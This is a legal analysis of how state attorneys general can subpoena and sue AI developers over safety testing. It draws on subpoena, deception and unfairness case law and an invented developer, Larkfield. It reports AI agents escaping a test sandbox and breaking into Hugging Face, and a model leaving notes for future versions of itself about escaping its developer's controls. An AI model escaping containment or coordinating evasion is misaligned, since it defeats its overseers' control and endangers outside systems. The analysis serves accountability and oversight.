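State statutes differ on what an attorney general needs before issuing an investigative subpoena. Many require reason to believe that someone has broken the law or is about to. California's Government Code is broader and lets the head of a state department investigate any subject within the department's jurisdiction. Neither standard requires anyone to have been injured, and a credible news report of escaped AI agents would normally satisfy both.

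If the company refuses to comply, the attorney general usually has to seek a court order through a motion to compel or a similar petition. The company risks contempt only if it then disobeys the order.

*United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, a 1950 US Supreme Court decision, is the leading authority on what a judge should ask before enforcing an agency's demand for information. The FTC had demanded reports from salt producers to check whether they were obeying an earlier order, and the companies objected that it was fishing for violations. The Court said an agency may investigate merely because it suspects a violation, or even because it wants assurance that there is none. A court should enforce the demand if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. A court may still refuse a demand so sweeping and so unrelated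 to the inquiry that it exceeds the agency's power. The California Supreme Court adopted essentially the same test for state subpoenas in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961).

The legal test for ordering a company to hand over records suits enforcement before harm occurs, because the judge doesn't ask whether the company broke the law or whether anyone was hurt. A developer that believes its experiment was lawful will therefore generally have to hand over the records first and argue that the experiment was lawful later.

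Enforcing a subpoena in court takes time, but a state can instead sue on the evidence it already has. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that California did so after OpenAI allegedly answered its subpoena with little beyond public material. Once it has sued, the state can use ordinary discovery to demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

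### Alabama's sixteen requests

Alabama, which had signed the August letter, was quick to follow it with a subpoena. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued the subpoena on 20 August, announced it on 24 August and gave OpenAI until 14 September to respond. The sixteen requests in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) cover:

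- the people involved in the intrusion and the testing that led to it, with all related documents;
- every network, account and device involved, and any damage to anyone;
- the safety measures for that testing, and how OpenAI discovered the intrusion;
- the unreleased model, and any evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking;
- every other case in which an OpenAI model broke into a system or used credentials it found on a public service;
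- notes that a model apparently left for future versions of itself on escaping OpenAI's controls;
- policies for safe evaluation, including any concerns that such policies were missing;
- every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test, with the related documents.

OpenAI could challenge these requests under *Morton Salt*. The state relies on its consumer protection statute, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe had broken that law. But the state does not ask what OpenAI told consumers. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that none of the requests mentions Alabama or its residents, and calls this the obvious objection to the subpoena's scope. OpenAI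 could also argue that an experiment on its own computers is not a consumer transaction.

Alabama can reasonably answer that OpenAI's public statements about safe testing are already available, and that the state can check them only against records of what happened in the tests. A court would probably accept this argument for records of the July testing and of similar escapes. The argument is weaker for a request that covers every concern about any model test, with no starting date. The definitions widen the request further, since "relating to" means relevant "in any way" and the drafters asked for "and" and "or" to be read as broadly as possible. Lawyers often draft subpoenas this broadly and expect to negotiate, and a judge can narrow an excessive request without throwing out the rest of the subpoena.

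The request for names is also troubling because it would require OpenAI to compile a list of its own critics, including people who may have wanted to stay unnoticed. Engineers who learn that an internal complaint could put their names in a state investigation may complain less. The Next Web reads the request as complementing the August letter's protection for whistleblowers, since the state would know whom to protect. Alabama could get most of the same evidence by asking for the complaints with the names removed, then requesting particular names when it wants to interview someone.

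### Delaware's second source of authority

Delaware served its own investigative subpoena on OpenAI after the break-in (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2 November 2026). The state has consumer protection powers and a separate interest in how OpenAI is run.

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit corporations. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone, so its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Jennings spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business, but after pressure from Jennings and California Attorney General Bonta, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in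 control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

In October 2025 Jennings said she would not object to the plan, in return for safety commitments. On safety and security questions, the new company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models, and can require protective measures, including halting a release. Its chair receives any safety information that goes to the company's directors. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. California obtained related commitments in a memorandum of understanding, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

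Delaware can therefore investigate matters that would be marginal in an ordinary consumer case, such as whether the committee knew about the July testing before it began, whether anyone told its chair about earlier escapes, and whether directors let commercial pressure affect decisions about the sandbox. If OpenAI broke these commitments, Delaware would have grounds for concern even if the company had misled no consumers and violated no AI statute.

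Under these commitments, the committee's most specific power is to halt a release, but the agents escaped during testing, before any release of the experimental model. The committee's general authority over development seems broad enough to cover such a test, but the announcement doesn't say when the company must consult the committee. Delaware has no comparable role at developers without a nonprofit parent, so other states cannot rely on it to investigate the whole industry this way.

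### What the company can object to

The most predictable objection is that disclosure would expose trade secrets, because competitors could learn from a company's test designs and training methods. Courts rarely let a company withhold everything for this reason. They can issue a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Before a case is filed, the office and the company can sign a confidentiality agreement with similar terms. California also makes it a crime, with some exceptions, for state officers to reveal confidential business information obtained through these subpoenas. The text of Alabama's subpoena does not provide for confidential treatment, so OpenAI would have to negotiate for it or find it elsewhere in state law. If Alabama is likely to share the material, the agreement should also bind the states that receive it.

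Privilege protects communications in which a client seeks legal advice or a lawyer gives it, and work that lawyers prepare for litigation. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so OpenAI could withhold a lawyer's memo about the break-in but not the server logs that the lawyer read. Reports by outside investigators are harder to classify. In 2020, after a data breach at Capital One, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over a report that the security firm Mandiant had prepared at the direction of the bank's lawyers. The court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. An AI company that investigates an escaped model mainly to repair its sandbox could also be ordered to hand over its report.

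The company can also object that a demand is too burdensome. OpenAI was already answering states before the break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that several states subpoenaed it in June about the safety of ChatGPT's users. New York led that investigation for 42 attorneys general, and it included questions about advertising, health data and the treatment of minors, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. By early November, Alabama, California, Delaware and the FTC had also subpoenaed the company. States can reduce the duplication by accepting one shared set of documents and asking for the most important records first.

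Security is a more serious objection here than in most consumer cases. Alabama asked for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model. Read literally, this includes the model's weights, and the instructions call for electronic material on a CD-ROM, DVD or external hard drive. A model that can break into other companies' servers should not be shipped on a portable drive. Logs may also describe unfixed software flaws. The state could send an expert to inspect the most dangerous material on an offline computer at the company, as parties to patent lawsuits often do with secret source code. The expert could also rerun tests on the company's own machines if the state needs that.

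### Challenges in federal court

A company can also claim that the state is using the subpoena to punish it for its speech, which would violate the First Amendment. Companies that make this claim often prefer federal court to state court, and federal judges have disagreed about when they may bring it there.

In 2021, soon after Twitter banned Donald Trump, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton demanded the company's records on how it moderated content. Twitter sued him in California. In 2022, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the suit was premature because Twitter could ignore the demand without penalty until Paxton went to court to enforce it.

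Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, did better in court. It had reported that the platform, now called X, placed advertisements beside neo-Nazi posts, and Paxton responded by investigating the group and demanding records. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order that temporarily blocked the demand. The judges found that the demand was probably retaliation and had already made the group more cautious in its reporting.

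In 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious group that runs pregnancy centers in New Jersey, could challenge a state subpoena in federal court. The state's attorney general had subpoenaed records that included donors' identities, and lower courts had told the group to raise its objections in state court first. The Supreme Court held that the demand for donor information had already injured the group's freedom of association enough to let it sue. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

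These rulings help an AI developer only if it can point to a similar burden on speech or association. OpenAI would find that difficult because the states began investigating after its agents broke into another company. A developer would have a better argument if a state subpoenaed it just after it had campaigned against an AI bill, or demanded its communications with political allies. An attorney general can reduce this risk by requesting testing records and not records of the company's lobbying.

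### How an investigation goes wrong

If a state office requests all of a company's records, the company may object, and the office may spend months negotiating and receive thousands of harmless emails before it sees a single log. An office investigating an escape could start by requesting the test plan, the sandbox configuration, the monitoring alerts, the messages among staff on duty, and any earlier warnings. These records would answer many of its questions, and it could use them to justify broader requests later.

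The office also needs people who can analyze what it receives. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, according to the August letter. Alabama's instructions call for most documents as page images, which suit letters and contracts, but make exceptions for spreadsheets and databases. A plain text log might not fall under either exception, and an analyst can do little with images of 17,000 actions. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company for its review of the restructuring. Investigating a sandbox similarly requires security engineers, and since few states can afford their own, a coalition could share them.

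Over time, companies may also learn to write less down. They can keep logs for less time, move discussions to disappearing messages or route every safety concern through a lawyer. In 2023, a federal judge in a dispute over Google's app store found that the company had let employees decide which chats to keep, even though many chats were automatically deleted after a day and Google had a duty to preserve relevant ones. A preservation letter helps only with records that exist, so it cannot make a company write down why it thought a sandbox was secure.

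A request for complaints like Alabama's could give companies a reason to discourage engineers from putting their worries in writing, since a company with no written criticism can truthfully answer that it has nothing to hand over. Penalties may strengthen that incentive. A statute can counter it by requiring companies to create records, as SB 1047's record-keeping duty would have done.

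## Suing over false statements about safety testing

Once a state office has a company's testing records, it can compare them with what the company told the public. If they conflict, the state may be able to sue for deception under its ordinary consumer protection statute. It doesn't need a law about AI or proof that the test was dangerous.

### What the state has to prove

The FTC set out the usual elements of deception in a 1983 policy statement, and many state courts follow it:

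- The company made a statement, left something out or did something else that conveyed a message.
- The message was likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The message was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their choices.

The circumstances include the audience, so a court will expect a hospital's technology staff to read a claim more critically than a parent choosing a chatbot would. It will also consider the overall impression, so a caveat on page 60 of a system card may not be enough to correct a bold claim on page one. Courts usually presume that a company's express claims about its product are material, because the company would be unlikely to have made them if they did not matter to customers.

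Under the older law of fraud, a buyer had to prove that the seller knew the statement was false, that the buyer relied on it and that he lost money as a result. Those rules suit a person seeking compensation, because the court has to know how much the lie cost him. But a state that wants a company to stop making a claim is also protecting people who haven't read it yet and so can't have relied on it. Most consumer protection statutes therefore drop these requirements when the state sues. Arizona's statute makes deception in selling or advertising unlawful whether or not it misled or damaged anyone.

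Some states still require proof of what the company knew or intended. In Colorado, the state generally has to show that the company made the false statement knowingly or recklessly. In Arizona, a claim based on an omission requires proof that the company meant others to rely on its silence. Florida and Arizona reserve civil penalties for willful violations, but both treat a violation as willful if the company should have known its conduct was prohibited. Loss becomes relevant again when a state seeks refunds, because someone has to determine who paid what.

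### Matching each statement to the record

To build a case about AI testing, an office first collects what the company published, including its system cards, safety framework, blog posts and sales documents. It saves dated copies because companies edit web pages. It then lists each factual statement in these documents and looks for internal records that would show whether the statement was true on the day the company made it.

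The dates matter because both sides of the comparison change. A description of a sandbox that was accurate in March may be false by June if engineers have since connected the sandbox to the internet and nobody has updated the page. If engineers discover in June that the sandbox was never fully isolated, the March statement was wrong but may have been honest. The office should also find out who approved each statement and what that person had seen, because this affects the penalty and, in a state like Colorado, whether there is a violation.

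Suppose that an invented developer, Larkfield, released a coding model on 4 May and published three statements that day.

| Larkfield's statement | Its internal record on 4 May | Likely view of a court |
|---|---|---|
| System card: "An outside laboratory completed a cyberattack evaluation before release." | The laboratory had received access on 2 May but had not started testing | Plainly false |
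| Blog post: "In 200 attempts, the model never got out of our sandbox." | The model had got out in 14 of 300 earlier attempts; staff then cut the time per attempt from eight hours to one and reported only the new run | True but misleading |
| Sales brochure: "We think our safety testing is the most thoughtful in the industry." | Nobody had compared Larkfield's tests with those of other companies | Opinion |

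The state could prove the first statement false with the system card and the laboratory's access log. Larkfield might answer that its staff had expected the evaluation to finish in time. That could defeat the state's claim in Colorado, if the mistake was not reckless, and reduce a penalty elsewhere, but in most states it would not excuse the statement. The statement is also material, because a bank deciding whether to let the model work on its software would want to know if outsiders had tested it.

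Every statement in the blog post is accurate, but a reader would conclude that the model could not easily escape, and Larkfield had 14 reasons to doubt that. The company's best defense would be that it had repaired the sandbox between the two runs, so the earlier results no longer applied. The office therefore needs the record of what changed, because the post may be fair if engineers closed the hole but is misleading if they only shortened the attempts.

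Nobody can measure which company's testing is "most thoughtful", so the claim in Larkfield's brochure is puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. The claim would be riskier if Larkfield's executives had agreed in writing that week that their rivals tested far more carefully. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court said that an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it or omits facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect. A state court could apply the same reasoning to a sales brochure.

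### Cases about the claim, not an injury

Texas has already used this approach against an AI company. Pieces Technologies sold software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, a hallucination being a false or misleading output. The Texas Attorney General's Office investigated and concluded that this figure was "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The office did not have to identify a patient harmed by a bad summary.

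Such a low error rate is hard to support. If it counts errors per summary, a company would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. Someone competent would have to check each summary against the patient's record. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but they were not necessarily all checked.

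Texas and Pieces settled in September 2024. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid nothing. It agreed to explain in its marketing what its accuracy figures mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, to have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company denied any violation and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The case shows what a state can negotiate, but it is weaker evidence of what a state can prove because no court decided who was right.

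Arizona obtained refunds in a similar case in 2017. Theranos had sold blood tests there while advertising them as accurate and reliable. Federal inspectors had found serious problems at one of its laboratories, and the company had voided or corrected about a tenth of its Arizona results. Theranos agreed in a settlement with the attorney general to repay about $4.65 million to some 176,000 customers. They received refunds whether or not their results were wrong, because they had all paid for a test that Theranos had misdescribed. The case is less useful against a developer that misdescribes a test of a model it has never sold, because Theranos's customers had lost money.

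Volkswagen made a false claim about the results of a test. It sold its diesel cars in the United States as clean, and they met the emissions limits in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University then measured some of the cars on the road and found far more pollution. In 2015, the company admitted that software in the cars detected laboratory tests and turned up the emissions controls during them. The next year, it agreed to pay more than $570 million for violating state consumer protection laws, as part of a much larger settlement.

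Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution would cause about 60 early deaths in the United States, but the states didn't have to identify any of the victims to show that "clean" was false. An AI developer would do something comparable if it ran its published safety tests on an unusually cautious version of a model and sold a different version. The state could check by testing the version on sale, as the West Virginia researchers did with the cars. It could not check this way if the developer used the model only internally.

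Of these four cases, California's action against Tesla came closest to a reasoned decision on the wording itself. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that still require an attentive driver, and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge refused Tesla's request to dismiss the case in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The judge held a hearing in July 2025.

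According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge considered Tesla's marketing and surveys of people who had seen it. She found the name "Full Self-Driving" simply false. She found "Autopilot" ambiguous, but concluded that Tesla had benefited from the ambiguity, since a reasonable person could think the car didn't need constant attention. Larkfield's blog post would fail for much the same reason.

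The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV accepted her findings but reduced the penalty. It gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for 30 days (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025)). Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". It dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and the DMV announced on 17 February 2026 that it would not suspend either license (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

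Four days before that announcement, Tesla sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*). The company had earlier complained that "not one single customer came forward" (Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*). But Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reported that the company's own poll found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names.

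Private buyers have had more trouble. In October 2026, a federal appeals court broke up a class action by Tesla owners because the owners had no proof that they all saw the same statement on the company's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The owners have asked the full court to reconsider. A state can usually avoid this problem because it needs to show only that the statement was likely to mislead the people who would see it.

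The Tesla case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The DMV began investigating in 2021, and Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing about five years later. AI companies often replace a model within months, so a case that took as long would end after the disputed system card had stopped mattering. An attorney general also lacks the DMV's most effective threat, which is to take away a company's license.

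### Pleading false claims alongside injuries

In 2026, several states made deception claims against OpenAI, but they also alleged injuries that had already occurred. Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) begins with OpenAI's marketing, including a statement that safety is "core to our mission", posts telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a farm. The state alleges that these advertisements never disclosed that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

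Florida then contrasts this marketing with evidence of errors. It cites fines that courts imposed on lawyers for citing cases ChatGPT had invented, and an international study in which AI chatbots got about 45 percent of questions about the news wrong in some way. It then turns to suicides, murders and the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The state makes ten claims, including negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

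Florida's complaint against OpenAI is a weak model for a case about testing. The state says it knows firsthand what OpenAI said in public, but it alleges everything else "upon information and belief", meaning it believes the facts but has yet to prove them. Much of its evidence comes from news reports and academic studies. These may show that ChatGPT is unreliable, but the study of news questions, which covered several companies' chatbots, does not show whether OpenAI ran the safety tests it described.

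Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their suits address testing more directly, alleging that OpenAI led users to believe it had tested ChatGPT adequately while it weakened safeguards for profit, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. The states also allege that OpenAI knowingly misled the public, according to Field (2026), *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks*. Proving knowledge would help them win larger penalties, and Idaho's statute requires the state to prove at least that OpenAI should have known.

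OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In November, California also alleged that the company's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to the Associated Press.

Alleging injuries in a deception claim helps a state show why the false statements mattered, and it supports a demand for damages. But it also lets OpenAI dispute what caused each death, which may require evidence about the person's health, family and months of conversations with ChatGPT. A claim that the company misdescribed a test doesn't require any of that evidence. A state with evidence of both the false statements and the injuries could ask the court to decide the deception claim first.

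The eight states also want a court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Proof of false advertising would justify an order to stop the advertising but would not, on its own, justify an order to stop a line of research, so the states will need their other claims to get the second order.

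### Vague promises, forecasts and the wrong audience

A company can often avoid a deception claim by being vague. A suit based only on the statement "Safety is core to our mission" would probably fail, because no test record could prove the statement false. A state has a better chance if it challenges the specific claims that companies tend to make alongside vague ones, such as how many experts tested a model or how often it refused a dangerous request.

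Claims like these also imply that the company has evidence for them. Under section 17508 of California's Business and Professions Code, the attorney general, a district attorney or a city attorney can demand the facts behind an advertising claim made to consumers in the state. Private plaintiffs have no such power. An office could use this section to ask a developer for the data behind an advertised safety score before drafting a broader subpoena.

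Forecasts are harder to challenge, because a prediction can be honest and still turn out wrong. Tesla argued that "full self-driving capability" described what its cars would do after software updates. The judge rejected this defense because Tesla had written in the present tense. An AI company that writes "our monitoring detects escape attempts" when the monitoring has not been built yet has the same problem. If it writes "we will test every model before release" and later skips a test, the state generally has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for it. SB 53 is more useful here, because a large developer that breaks a promise in its safety framework violates that law whatever it intended.

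Some statements about testing are not aimed at consumers. Researchers and officials are probably the main readers of a system card, and OpenAI could argue that nobody chose ChatGPT because of a footnote about its sandbox. The Texas case against Pieces partly answers this argument, because the state treated the company's figures as possible violations of consumer protection law even though its customers were hospitals. Much depends on the wording of the statute. Arizona's statute requires a connection to a sale or advertisement, while California's UCL covers business practices likely to deceive the public. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk does not require a consumer audience.

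Materiality remains a problem for statements about purely internal experiments. Customers obviously care whether the model they are buying is safe, but they care less about how the company isolates a model it may never sell. A state could answer that an escaped model could target businesses connected to the internet, including OpenAI's own customers. That argument seems right for a company choosing an AI supplier after the Hugging Face break-in, but it is much less convincing for a student using ChatGPT to revise an essay.

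### Free speech and scientific claims

The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading advertising, so a developer will try to show that its statements about testing don't fall into that category. Tesla also made a free-speech argument and complained that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). Neither argument allowed Tesla to keep the wording.

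*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is probably the most useful precedent for California. Nike had defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. A critic sued under the UCL, alleging that the statements were false, and Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate. The California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included its customers. A company's statements about how it tests its models are similar. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling, and the parties settled, so the constitutional question remains open outside California.

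Research papers deserve more protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court in New York dismissed a false-advertising suit over a journal article comparing treatments for premature babies. The court reasoned that if scientists describe their data and methods accurately, disputes over their conclusions should be left to other scientists. But in *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), another federal appeals court upheld a verdict against companies that had put contested scientific claims in their sales material.

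A state could draw the same distinction with AI tests. The number of times a company ran a test is a fact. Whether a test for deception really measures deception is a scientific question, and an attorney general who sues over it will be asking a judge to settle a dispute among researchers. A system card contains both kinds of statement and accompanies a product launch, so the office should sue only over false statements of fact, such as a claim that the company ran a test 500 times when it ran it 200 times.

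### The risk that companies say less

Just as SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, a suit over one wrong figure in a detailed system card could lead them to publish shorter ones, because a company that says nothing about a test has usually deceived nobody. The public would then know less about AI testing than it did before the suit. This risk is greater where the state doesn't have to prove intent, since even careful staff make mistakes in long technical documents.

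SB 53 sets a minimum for disclosure by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, although a law that compels speech can raise constitutional questions. Customers also give developers a reason to disclose, since a hospital or bank that cannot learn how a model was tested may buy from a competitor. These pressures probably won't keep developers publishing the most useful details, such as failed tests, which companies have never had to publish in full.

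The choice of cases matters more. Suing over Larkfield's invented evaluation gives honest companies no reason to say less, because they can avoid liability by telling the truth. Suing over a mistake that the company corrected within days would give honest companies a reason to say less. The Pieces settlement is a better model, because Texas let the company keep its accuracy figures if it explained them or had an auditor check them. State AG Report says Pieces also had to disclose any known risk of error, so hospitals should have ended up with more information.

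## Suing over unfair or unlawful testing

If a developer runs a dangerous test in its sandbox but has published nothing about the sandbox, a state can still claim that the testing was an unfair business practice or, in California, an unlawful one, because neither claim requires a false statement. California's suit lists "deficient safety procedures" and the testing of a dangerous product without oversight separately from misleading statements, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

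### The federal formula

Section 5 of the U.S. Congress' *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914), as later amended, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress did not say what made a practice unfair until 1994, when it added the subsection that is now 15 U.S.C. 45(n). Under that subsection, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
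- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC may also consider public policy, but not as its main reason.

An escaped AI agent that shut down a hospital's computers would clearly cause a substantial injury, and the patients could not have avoided it. In a case about a test that has not yet hurt anyone, the argument is therefore mostly about whether the injury is likely and how to weigh the benefits of testing.

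### What the states use instead

Not all states have adopted this formula, and a count depends on how one classifies states whose courts have quoted more than one test. Delaware's statute uses nearly the same words, including "likely". New York banned only deceptive practices until February 2026, when a new law added unfair practices and defined them in much the same way. Iowa, whose attorney general organized the August letter to OpenAI, defines an unfair practice as one that "causes" substantial, unavoidable injury. Its definition does not mention injury that is only likely, so Iowa may find it harder to sue over a risk.

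Courts in Massachusetts, Connecticut and Illinois use versions of an older test, which the FTC devised in 1964 while considering cigarette warnings. They ask whether a practice offends public policy, is unethical or oppressive, or causes consumers substantial injury. A state can sometimes win on public policy alone, which helps when nobody has been hurt. Texas has no general ban on unfair practices, so its attorney general would probably have to prove a false statement or sue under another statute.

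California's UCL covers "virtually any type of business activity", according to *California's Unfair Competition Law*, a law firm's guide by Strickland, Newman and colleagues. The statute bans unfair practices without defining "unfair", and the state's appeals courts have used three tests in consumer cases. Some courts weigh the harm to victims against the usefulness of the company's conduct. Others require the practice to violate a public policy found in a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation. Still others borrow from the federal formula. The California Supreme Court has acknowledged the disagreement but hasn't settled it.

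The attorney general would have the strongest case under the first test, because a judge could weigh a serious risk without first deciding whether the harm was likely. Under the second test, he could point to the policy behind SB 53 or the state's computer-crime law.

### What counts as likely

The best-known dispute over the word "likely" concerned LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. A security company found and downloaded the file in 2008. The FTC brought a case in 2013, but it never identified a patient who had suffered identity theft.

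An administrative law judge dismissed the case in 2015. He took "likely" to mean probable and found that the FTC had proved only that harm was possible. The FTC's commissioners then overruled him, as Ropes & Gray, which represented LabMD on appeal, recounts in *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD* (2018). In their July 2016 opinion, they reasoned that a practice could be unfair even if the chance of injury was low, provided the injury would be large enough. They also found that exposing medical information was a substantial injury in itself.

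The commissioners could rely on a 1984 case in which the FTC found that International Harvester had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. About a dozen people had been hurt, one fatally, across some 1.3 million tractors. That rate is very low for a practice the FTC called unfair, but the injuries had already happened, so the FTC didn't have to predict them.

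A federal appeals court suspended the order in November 2016 at LabMD's request. The court did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood, and it doubted that an intangible injury to privacy was enough. The ruling was preliminary, and many people expected the final decision to settle the matter.

In June 2018, the court held in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* that the FTC's order was unenforceable (Tjoflat, 2018). The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but they struck down the order because it told the company to overhaul its security to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", a phrase quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), an advocacy group that favors limits on regulators. Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018) complains that the two sides spent only six pages of their combined briefs on this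 point.

The court did require unfairness to be grounded in a statute or another established source of law, as Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC* notes. This is hard to reconcile with section 45(n), under which public policy cannot be the FTC's main reason for finding a practice unfair. But a state that follows the ruling can meet the requirement by relying on negligence law, which has long required people to take reasonable care not to injure others.

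The FTC had a second setback in 2017, when a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed its unfairness claim against D-Link, a maker of internet routers and cameras. The FTC had sued over security flaws that could let strangers watch people in their homes, but it had not identified a single customer whose information anyone had taken. The judge therefore thought it had alleged only a possibility of injury. He suggested that it might have done better by arguing that customers had paid for devices less secure than D-Link advertised. Some of the deception claims survived, and in 2019 D-Link settled, agreeing to run a software security program and have outsiders assess it every two years for ten years.

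Other judges have accepted claims based on risk. In 2024, a federal judge in Idaho let the FTC proceed with a lawsuit against Kochava, a company that sold location data from people's phones. The FTC argued that buyers could use the data to stalk or harass the phones' owners. The judge had dismissed an earlier complaint for failing to show that the risk was significant, so the FTC had added more detail.

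These federal rulings don't bind state courts interpreting state statutes, although many states tell their courts to take guidance from federal decisions. A state that sued over an unsafe sandbox before any model had escaped would be in roughly the FTC's position in D-Link. After an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, the state could point to an actual injury, but it would still have to argue that far worse ones are likely.

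### A calculation with invented numbers

A practice that is unlikely to cause harm can still be called unfair, usually because a precaution would cost less than the losses it could be expected to prevent. Judge Learned Hand described negligence this way in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge, and a court can use the same comparison to weigh harms against benefits in an unfairness case.

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, runs 500 cyberattack tests a year, and that outsiders lose $20 million on average when a model breaks out. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breakout, the expected yearly loss is 500 × 0.001 × $20 million, or $10 million. Better containment would cost $3 million a year and prevent nine out of ten breakouts, avoiding $9 million of that loss.

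| Chance of a breakout per test | Chance of at least one in a year | Expected yearly loss | Loss avoided by better containment | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | $100 million | $90 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | $10 million | $9 million | Yes |
| 1 in 3,000 | 15% | $3.3 million | $3 million | Breaks even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $1 million | $0.9 million | No |

At 1 in 1,000, Larkfield should clearly buy the better containment. But a breakout in a given year is less likely than not, so the state would lose if "likely" meant "probable" and the court considered only one year. Over three years, the chance rises to 78 percent. A state should therefore define the practice as the whole testing program, which also fits the statutory word "practice" better than a single test does.

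Counting more tests doesn't help as much with a rare disaster. Suppose each test also has a one-in-a-million chance of a breakout that does $10 billion of damage. This adds $5 million to the expected yearly loss, enough to justify the better containment even if ordinary breakouts never happen. But the chance of the disaster in any year is only 1 in 2,000. The FTC's commissioners could have called this unfair under their 2016 reasoning, but the judges who suspended their order probably would not have.

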